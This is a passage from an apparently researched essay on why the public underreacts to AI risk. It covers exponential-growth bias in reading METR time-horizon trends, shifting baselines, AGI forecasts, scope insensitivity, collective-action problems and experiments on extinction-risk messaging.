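If disbelief explains the result, the experiment is good evidence about the effect of announcing dates but much weaker evidence about the effect of delay. To test whether nearness raises concern, researchers would need to compare people who believe different dates. The experiment was also about effects on jobs, which people can easily picture however far off they are. A date might matter more for loss of control over AI, or it might be even less believable.

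### Straight lines and doublings

People also underestimate how soon something that grows by a constant factor will become large. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated this in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975) by giving people the start of a series, such as a pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 in successive years, and asking for its value five years later.

People tend to underestimate exponential growth. If a number has reached 148 and is multiplied by about 2.7 at each step, it will be about 22,000 five steps later. Someone who just adds the last increase, 93, five times gets 613. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to guess less than a tenth of the right number. Explaining exponential growth to them didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities. Trippenbach and colleagues list this bias among the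 barriers to public engagement with extinction risk from AI.

AI progress offers a live example. The evaluation organisation METR tracks a model's time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models now reach about 27 hours. If the trend holds for another year, the result is:

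27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 270 hours

That is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. On the same trend, the figure a year ago would have been 2.7 hours. Someone who extrapolates linearly sees a gain of about 24 hours over the past year and expects another 24 in the next.

| Months from now | Doubling every 3.6 months | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 6 | 86 hours | 39 hours |
| 12 | 270 hours | 51 hours |
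| 24 | 2,700 hours | 76 hours |

The straight-line guess is off by a factor of about two after six months, which is easy to overlook, but by a factor of 36 after two years.

The public expects much slower progress than experts do, though this bias can't fully explain why. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median prediction for when AI would complete 8-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2037 among the public, 2030 among AI experts and 2028 among superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). But the public also expected the length of task AI can complete at that success rate to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3 hours by the end of the year. Even a straight line through those two points reaches 8 hours in 2029. Many respondents must either expect progress to slow down or have answered the two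 questions without comparing them.

Someone who knows that growth is exponential can still get the forecast wrong, because the doubling time can change. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR forecaster describes a prediction she made in January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. She guessed it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. A month later, METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours looks close to her guess, but METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

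The size of the time horizon is also much less certain than its growth. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 12-hour estimate had an error range from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, however, it would move any given milestone only about four months earlier or later.

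A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his claim about shorter horizons. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably no more than a few hours.

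OpenAI's figures still show fast growth. In March, agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they succeeded on 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months. Naam measures growth at an 80% success rate, where it was slower. The higher threshold matters for predicting when companies can leave AI unsupervised, since few managers would accept failure half the time. But his evidence doesn't support the claim that growth is linear.

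### Changes that people stop noticing

Some changes look fast on a chart but get little notice from the people living through them, because they compare the present with the recent past. The biologist Daniel Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome in 1995. He observed that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there, so stocks could decline for a century without any one generation seeing most of the fall.

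Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested this idea with 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. Some old fishers had caught 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although people in their own communities could remember it.

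A baseline can also shift within one person's memory. Moore and colleagues (2019) analysed more than two billion Twitter posts and estimated that Americans judge whether the weather is unusual by comparing it with what they experienced roughly two to eight years earlier. People stopped remarking on repeated extreme temperatures, but those temperatures still worsened the mood of their posts.

Political scientists study a related problem in governments, the creeping crisis. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines it as a threat to important values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space. By this definition, smaller events give warning of the threat, attention to it rises and falls, and authorities never deal with it adequately. The definition is useful because it covers threats that people already know about. But it includes the inadequate response,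 so calling something a creeping crisis doesn't explain why the response was inadequate. Shifting baselines are one possible explanation.

Growing reliance on AI decisions could fit this pattern. In a hypothetical benefits office, staff start by reviewing every decision that an AI system recommends. Because the system performs well and time is short, they review 10% fewer each year than the year before. After ten years they review 35% of decisions. Someone who joined in year eight has seen the share fall only from 43% to 35%, and may consider 43% the proper standard. Nobody in the office decided that about two thirds of cases should go without human review. If this happened across an economy, it would be part of what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment.

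There is some evidence that AI research itself is rapidly becoming more reliant on AI. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. But OpenAI measures this reliance, publishes the results, and reports that humans remain central to the work, so the change is being noticed. Staff at the benefits office are more likely to forget how many decisions people used to review, since the office may never have recorded the number.

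The comparison with fishing is limited because fish stocks fell over decades, while office workers who use AI agents can easily remember how they worked in 2022. About two thirds of Americans already say AI is moving too fast, which suggests that they have noticed the change. Shifting baselines are more likely to hide particular losses, such as a skill or a layer of review, than the arrival of AI as a whole.

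### Is advanced AI still distant?

The public's expected dates depend heavily on the milestone. In the Swedish survey *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), 28.4% of 1,026 respondents expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, and those who did generally put it more than 20 years away. But *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that Americans expected sentient AI sooner in 2023 than in 2021, with a median forecast of five years in 2023. These results are compatible, since a system could feel things without being very capable, but they make it unsafe to assume that the public sees all advanced AI as remote.

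Some forecasters no longer consider advanced AI remote. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

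Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%.

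Outsiders can't fully check this evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the assessment "is missing too much". The blogger thezvi agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecast dates should move closer, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

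The forecasts have also shifted considerably within a year, and could shift back. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, AI 2027. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

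The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts are much later. Its expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

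Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since AI could transform research years before it could do every office job cheaply. But AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as capable as the panel's AGI, so the two groups still disagree. The panel also answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and it underestimated short-term progress. Its experts expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured one of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. This is a reason to move the panel's dates closer, though not necessarily all the way to 2027.

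Even the panel's dates are not very distant. The experts gave a 25% chance that AGI will arrive by 2039 if it arrives this century, or roughly 20% overall. A parent told of a one-in-five chance of AGI before her newborn turned 13 would probably not call it a problem for another generation.

If the early dates for powerful AI are right, delay explains less of the attention gap. With the hyperbolic formula and k at 0.12, a harm in 2050 has a weight of 26 out of 100, while a harm one year away has a weight of 89. A person who accepted the earlier date would therefore have to be about three and a half times as concerned, unless something other than delay kept her calm. But harm could come later than powerful AI does, and a slow loss of human influence could still take years after 2027.

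People also act on when they expect AGI to arrive, whether or not they are right. Someone who expects it in 2060 may heavily discount the danger in 2026, even if AGI is a year away. Pollsters could find out how common this is by asking the same voters when they expect AGI and how much AI matters to their vote.

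## Why large harms without a clear victim or culprit draw less response

A harm can be close and well documented and still get little response, because it affects so many people that no victim stands out, or has so many causes that no culprit does. Psychologists attribute this to how people feel about large numbers and wrongdoing. The simpler explanation from economists and political scientists is that one person gains almost nothing by attending to a risk that everyone shares. The psychological explanation is better known, but several of the experiments behind it have not held up.

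### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska, and Exxon faced claims for damage to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Researchers can price such damage through contingent valuation, which means asking people what they would pay to prevent it. Exxon hired economists to test the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked visitors to two shopping malls near Atlanta what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds where migrating waterfowl landed and died. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in how many birds the covers would save each year.

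| Birds saved per year | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

The average offer was 10% higher for saving a hundred times as many birds. The 855 offers in the table varied so widely that the true difference could be about $35 instead of $8, but the average could not have risen anywhere near a hundredfold. Economists call this scope insensitivity, meaning that the amount people will pay to solve a problem barely depends on its size.

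Exxon had an interest in discrediting the method, although Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test. In a second experiment, people likewise offered no more to limit the damage from all oil spills than from small spills alone. Of those asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% said yes, but only 3% of those asked to name their own figure named $1,000 or more. Many evidently had no price in mind beforehand and may have been expressing general support for wildlife.

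There are also reasons to be cautious about the bird study. Each person saw only one of the three numbers of deaths, so nobody could compare them. The economist Michael Hanemann objected in 1994 that the questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of the bird population, and that even the largest share was only about 2%. Few people could afford to raise an $80 offer a hundredfold, however much they valued the birds.

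The bird study is not the only evidence. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a reply to the method's critics, cites more than 30 tests in which separate groups considered problems of different sizes. Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of behavioural research, reports two replications of a donation experiment in which people offered more for 20 children than for one, although the original participants had offered roughly the same for both. People in the replications offered only somewhat more, far less than 20 times as much. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* describes what its subtitle calls "an unsuccessful quest" to close that gap by asking people about one person first and then about larger groups.

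### From a curve for money to a curve for lives

As the number of lives at risk grows, people respond less and less to each additional one, an effect now usually called psychic numbing. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, compares it to eyesight, where a faint light that is visible in a dark room disappears in a bright one. He recalls that when he first saw prospect theory's value curve, on which each further dollar matters a little less, he ran to Tversky and told him it was terrible. If the curve also applied to lives, a life that mattered enormously when it was the only one at risk would lose value once others were at risk too. Slovic and his colleagues went on to study this effect.

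The curve estimated for money is far too straight to explain the bird study. With an exponent of 0.88, a hundred times as many birds should seem about 58 times as valuable (100^0.88). For the value to rise by only 10%, the exponent would have to be about 0.02, which makes the curve almost flat. Slovic says the curve for lives flattens much sooner, perhaps by the fifth or sixth child. That describes the results reasonably well, but the curve doesn't predict much if researchers can adjust it to fit each experiment.

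In *Insensitivity to the value of human life*, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000, so participants demanded about 11 times as many lives for the same money. This could be numbing, but it could also be a sensible guess that money goes further against a common disease.

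The same paper also found that people judged a programme that saved a fixed number of lives to be more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. Ziano and colleagues tried to repeat this three times and found the opposite, according to FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in a database of replications.

Slovic also argues that compassion can shrink, and not merely level off, as the number of victims rises. In a 2005 experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, people gave much more to one sick child who needed $300,000 than to a group of eight who needed the same sum. But when researchers repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 1,835 Americans, the number of children made no difference to what people said they would give. Slovic also points to the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when about 800,000 people died in 100 days and other countries did nothing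 to stop it. This is weak evidence too, because Slovic himself says that leaders gave priority to security and to the costs of intervening, and nobody knows whether they would have done more about a smaller massacre.

### One child with a photograph

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested the identifiable victim effect in charitable giving. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave each person a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters contained figures about hunger in Africa, and others had a photograph and short description of a little girl. People gave an average of $1.17 after the figures and $2.83 after the photograph and description.

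Half the participants had first read a short lesson about the effect. They gave $1.26 after seeing the figures and $1.36 after seeing the photograph. The lesson seemed to reduce giving to the girl without increasing giving to anyone else, so explaining the bias may not be a good way to correct it.

However, the basic effect may hardly exist. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* reports that Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2024 and found no support for the effect. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 earlier results and found an average correlation of only .05 between identifying a victim and helping. When Maier and colleagues allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to .002. In the experiment with vivid stories about AI, individual victims raised concern only slightly more than statistics did.

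Yet the public sent more than $700,000 to "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. Experiments may miss part of the reason. Participants read whatever the researcher gives them, but in ordinary life an editor first has to choose the story, and a named child gives reporters someone to write about. Victims like Adam Raine may therefore matter a great deal to public attention, even if a name and a photograph do little to change the feelings of people already reading.

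### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

Human extinction would have more victims than any other disaster, and most people agree that it would be bad. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked whether people also find it uniquely bad, meaning much worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three possible outcomes:

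- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population
- a catastrophe that kills everyone

Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order. They then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. With 8 billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is another 1.6 billion, but only those last deaths end humanity's future. People who choose the second difference must therefore give that future a lot of weight.

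Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States one of five versions of the question. The table shows what share of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people and kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
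| Basic, with a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a near-perfect future unless it dies out | 77% | 67% |

Every change raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad, although in the United States the increase for sterilisation could have been due to chance. Among 196 Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 77% in the version with a near-perfect future. Among people who already considered existential risk the most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

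Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder is the best evidence for this, though some participants may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. The version with a near-perfect future is harder to interpret because it changes the facts by guaranteeing that survivors will recover and that their descendants will be much happier than people are today. Someone who doubts both could answer the two versions differently without neglecting the long-term consequences in either.

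Someone who counted deaths carefully and cared about nothing else would give the same answer to the basic question as the majority did, so that answer is not evidence of scope insensitivity. It is also a poor explanation for why governments spend so little on preventing extinction, because a person who considers 6.4 billion deaths nearly as bad as 8 billion has ample reason to prevent both. The result matters more for gradual disempowerment, which might kill nobody. Most of the harm would then be a long-term loss of the kind participants tended to overlook.

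The same team ran the American and Oxford replications. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) again found that most people, in China as well as the United States, think extinction would be bad, but they did not repeat the comparison with near-extinction. Of the Americans asked about extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, but another American sample ranked it sixth among eight issues, just below law and order.

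Coleman and colleagues also tested whether people give extinction a low priority because they don't grasp its size. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to become the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk to a single city of a million people. Thinking about the city lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so participants did understand the difference in scale. But they were no more willing to put extinction ahead of healthcare, education and other issues. Making the size of a harm clear may change the threshold people state without changing their priorities.

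### Nobody to blame

A structural risk can lack a culprit even when people cause all of the harm. Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to spend six months testing a new model. If both test, each earns $3 billion. If only one tests, it earns nothing and its rival earns $5 billion. If neither tests, each earns $1 billion and the public faces a greater danger. Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them, even though each would earn more if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Governments face the same problem if each fears that a rival will gain an advantage by putting AI in charge of weapons.

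If two rival companies release untested models and something goes wrong, each can say that being the only one to test would have ruined it and still left the other's untested model on the market. Neither wanted an accident, and neither necessarily broke a rule. People normally blame someone who meant harm or was careless, and here it's hard to identify such a person.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert suggested in 2006 that global warming fails to alarm people partly because nobody is plotting it. Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff developed the idea in a 2012 article on climate change and moral judgement. They argued that deliberate wrongs provoke moral feeling most readily, while climate change is a side effect of driving and heating homes. People can therefore understand the harm without feeling the outrage they would feel at an attack.

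Some evidence supports the idea that people react less strongly to harms without a clear culprit. Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin reported in 2014 that people judged the same environmental damage, such as the same number of dead birds, to be worse when humans caused it than when nature did. Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron found in 2002 that people considered indirect harm more moral than direct harm. Earlier work cited by Small and colleagues found that people were angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one, which helped explain why they punished the identified one more.

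Sabotage and competition between companies are both human causes, so comparing human causes with natural ones doesn't isolate the effect of intent on responses to AI harms. To do that, researchers would have to describe the same AI disaster to two groups, as a deliberate act to one and as a result of competition to the other. Americans do worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, but this doesn't isolate intent either, since people can easily see a rogue AI agent as a villain.

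The public can also find culprits where a game theorist sees none. Many people in Britain already expect AI to benefit mainly the rich, so they could easily come to blame the rich for what goes wrong, and sometimes they would be right. A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma can ask for a law that makes every company test its models. If it lobbies against that law instead, people can reasonably blame it for that.

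But naming a culprit doesn't always help. S. Mo Jang reported in 2013 that Americans who read about Americans' excessive energy use were less inclined to attribute climate change to humans than those who read about China's. Hundreds of millions of people use AI products, and they may be equally reluctant to accept that their own choices contribute to the risks.

### What one person gains

The economist Mancur Olson explained inaction by incentives rather than feelings. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that large groups often fail to pursue a goal that all their members share, because each member gets the benefit whether or not she helps. Safety from an AI catastrophe is a benefit of this kind, since preventing extinction would protect everyone, including people who did not campaign against it.

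Suppose an AI safety law would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people, or $100 billion. If one more person spends a weekend campaigning for it, its chance of passing rises by one in 10 million. Her weekend is worth $10,000 to the public but only a hundredth of a cent to her, so if she considers only her own interests, she will stay at home. If the law would also cost five companies $2 billion each, their total loss would be a tenth of the public's gain, but each company would have good reason to spend millions on lobbyists. So the law may fail even if everyone fully understands the danger.

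The same logic applies to learning about a risk. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters have little reason to study policy, since a single vote almost never decides an election. Someone who spends a month reading about AI safety uses her own time but shares the benefit of her better vote with the whole country.

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that rare catastrophes are even harder to address than a tragedy of the commons, in which, for example, each fishing crew catches too much because the others share the damage. Societies can learn from experience to overcome commons problems together, but they can't learn this way from a catastrophe that has never happened. Wiener attributes the neglect of these risks to both psychological shortcuts and political forces.

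Incentives may make expert warnings useless. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models people who all contribute to a shared harm and hear from an expert whose advice they cannot check. The expert cares about everyone's welfare, and so wants each contributor to cut back more than is in that contributor's own interest. The contributors might therefore suspect exaggeration. In the model, when there are many contributors or the damage is not severe, they ignore the expert and act on what they already believed. This result applies better to climate change than to the most advanced AI, which only a handful of companies build and which could do extremely severe damage.

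### What would tell the explanations apart

If the response depends on feelings, a named victim or an obvious villain should make people care more, even when their personal stake hasn't changed. If it depends on incentives, people may be very worried and tell a pollster so, which takes no effort, but still do nothing. They should act mainly when they belong to a small group, have a lot to lose or receive a private reward for joining in. The families at Love Canal fit the incentive explanation well, since there were only hundreds of them and each had a home and children at risk.

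Americans worry about AI but do little about it, as Olson would expect. Coleman and colleagues' participants also seem to have recognized the problem. They rated governments' ability to reduce the risk of extinction at 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a typical citizen's at 3.0.

Incentives explain less about how voters rank issues. A single vote is no more likely to fix the economy than to make AI safe, so self-interest gives a voter no reason to prefer one to the other when voting. At most, it explains why voters know more about prices, which they see whenever they shop, than about AI safety. Self-interest also can't easily explain why people give money to a stranger's child.

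Job loss is a hard case for any theory that people ignore harms that are slow and have no culprit. Unemployment is among the public's leading worries about AI, even though each employer that automates may only be keeping up with its competitors. People might worry because they can easily picture themselves as victims, or because their own salaries are at stake. Both explanations predict the same worry, since anyone who can picture losing her job also has a salary to lose.

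Polls have found more worry about mass unemployment than about people's own jobs. These results slightly support the view that feelings, and not only self-interest, shape people's concern. But a purely selfish person might also fear mass unemployment because it could lower her wages or raise her taxes.

Incentives look more important for action. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, a union of about 11,500 film and television writers, went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. The writers were few, each had a career to protect, and they already had a union. They also had particular studios to be angry with, so moral feeling may also have played a part. People who face gradual disempowerment would have none of these advantages. Each would lose a little influence at about the same time as everyone else, with no employer to bargain with and no smaller group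 with more reason than the rest to organise.

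## What experiments with AI risk messages found

Critics of warnings that AI could cause human extinction complain that the warnings are so gripping they distract people from harms AI already causes, or that they leave most people unmoved. Researchers have tested both claims, and the evidence is mostly against the first and somewhat in favour of the second.

### A limited supply of worry

The first complaint, known as the distraction hypothesis, spread in 2023. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American, and complained that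 too much AI research comes from companies or industry-funded academics. Some critics also suspect that talk of extinction suits technology companies by drawing attention away from what their products do now.

The hypothesis resembles an older idea in psychology, the finite pool of worry. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested in 1991 that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. Elke Weber used the idea in her 2006 article to help explain why climate change frightened so few people.

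The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test of the idea that new worries displace old ones, and the evidence went largely against it. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. In 2023, Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Weber herself, reported that people who worried more about COVID did not worry less about the climate, although attention to the climate fell as attention to COVID rose.

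The distraction hypothesis has two versions. Extinction warnings might make people less concerned about problems such as biased hiring software. Or they might leave that concern intact but take up newspaper space, hearings and grants that would otherwise have gone to those problems.

### Five headlines about the end of the world

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first version in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

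Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment used all three ratings.

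The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing. The earlier result comes from February for capability and from May for likelihood and impact.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
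| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck, so the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. After that adjustment, only three results in the table are statistically reliable: both increases in the first row and the February increase of 0.18 in the second.

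The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the May experiment. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment, and the larger June experiment found a slight rise. The simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if real. The June results alone make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

Extinction headlines may even have made people warier of AI in general. That would fit the earlier survey in which people who worried about one effect of AI tended to worry about the others. However, Hoes and Gilardi's participants distinguished existential risks from immediate ones.

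Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. Their three main ratings don't fully support this conclusion, because none of them measures concern. Participants rated the immediate harms as more likely, which is expected because some of them are already happening.

More strangely, participants rated the impact of the existential risks about the same as that of the immediate harms. They may not have believed in the existential risks enough to picture them, or a ten-point scale may leave too little room to rate anything much worse than a serious harm. In that case, the scale would hide an insensitivity to size similar to that in the study of oil-soaked birds.

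### Front pages, grants and hearings

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. Her participants answered questions right after reading five headlines, whereas people outside the experiments see such headlines over years. By 2024 many people in the control group must also have read about extinction, which would make the effect of five more headlines look smaller.

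Ratings also don't force trade-offs, but an editor has only one front page and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

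No one can run an experiment on parliaments, but we can look at what happened after the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news in the spring of 2023. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright rose, but searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell.

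*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion after examining each premise of the distraction argument: that politicians have turned towards future dangers, that talk of existential risk caused this, and that such a turn would detract from addressing present harms. It finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown, but accepts that some distraction could occur.

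The best example for the other side is the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Of its four roundtables on risk, three covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments could best handle bias, misinformation and job loss. This is a decent reason for one summit to specialise, but a critic could fairly reply that prime ministers don't attend those existing processes.

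We can't tell from this evidence how much attention present harms would have received without the extinction warnings. ChatGPT had made everything about AI more newsworthy, so interest in bias could have grown even if the warnings drew some attention away from it. Still, anyone who expected efforts against present harms to visibly lose funding or legislation should have changed their mind by now, and some people have. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype, said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He distinguished the feared effect on individual opinions from the feared effect on the coalitions that lobby for policy, and thought neither had happened.

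### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that, roughly speaking, messages about extinction don't distract people because they don't interest them. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent picked the most and least compelling of four random messages 15 times, and so saw a typical message three or four times.

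Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also scored very well, and their scores were the most consistent across the three messages. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

The abstract slightly overstates the result when it calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics". The theme came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

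With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also pull down a theme's average a lot. A line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real did this to the mental health theme. Without it, people picked the other two mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues reasonably argue that the theme mattered more than the style of the message, but better-written extinction messages might have done somewhat better.

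A more basic limit is that the test ranks messages against each other, so one must come last even if all of them work. Suppose 60% of people would sign a petition about jobs and 58% would sign one about extinction. Extinction could still lose by a wide margin if most people found the jobs message slightly more compelling. The test is good evidence about which message to put on a leaflet with room for only one, but much weaker evidence that extinction messages fail to mobilise people, because nobody in the test had to act on a message and no group saw extinction messages alone.

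The result for jobs has a similar weakness. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore outperform the others and still mostly lead people to retrain rather than write to Congress.

### What people searched for

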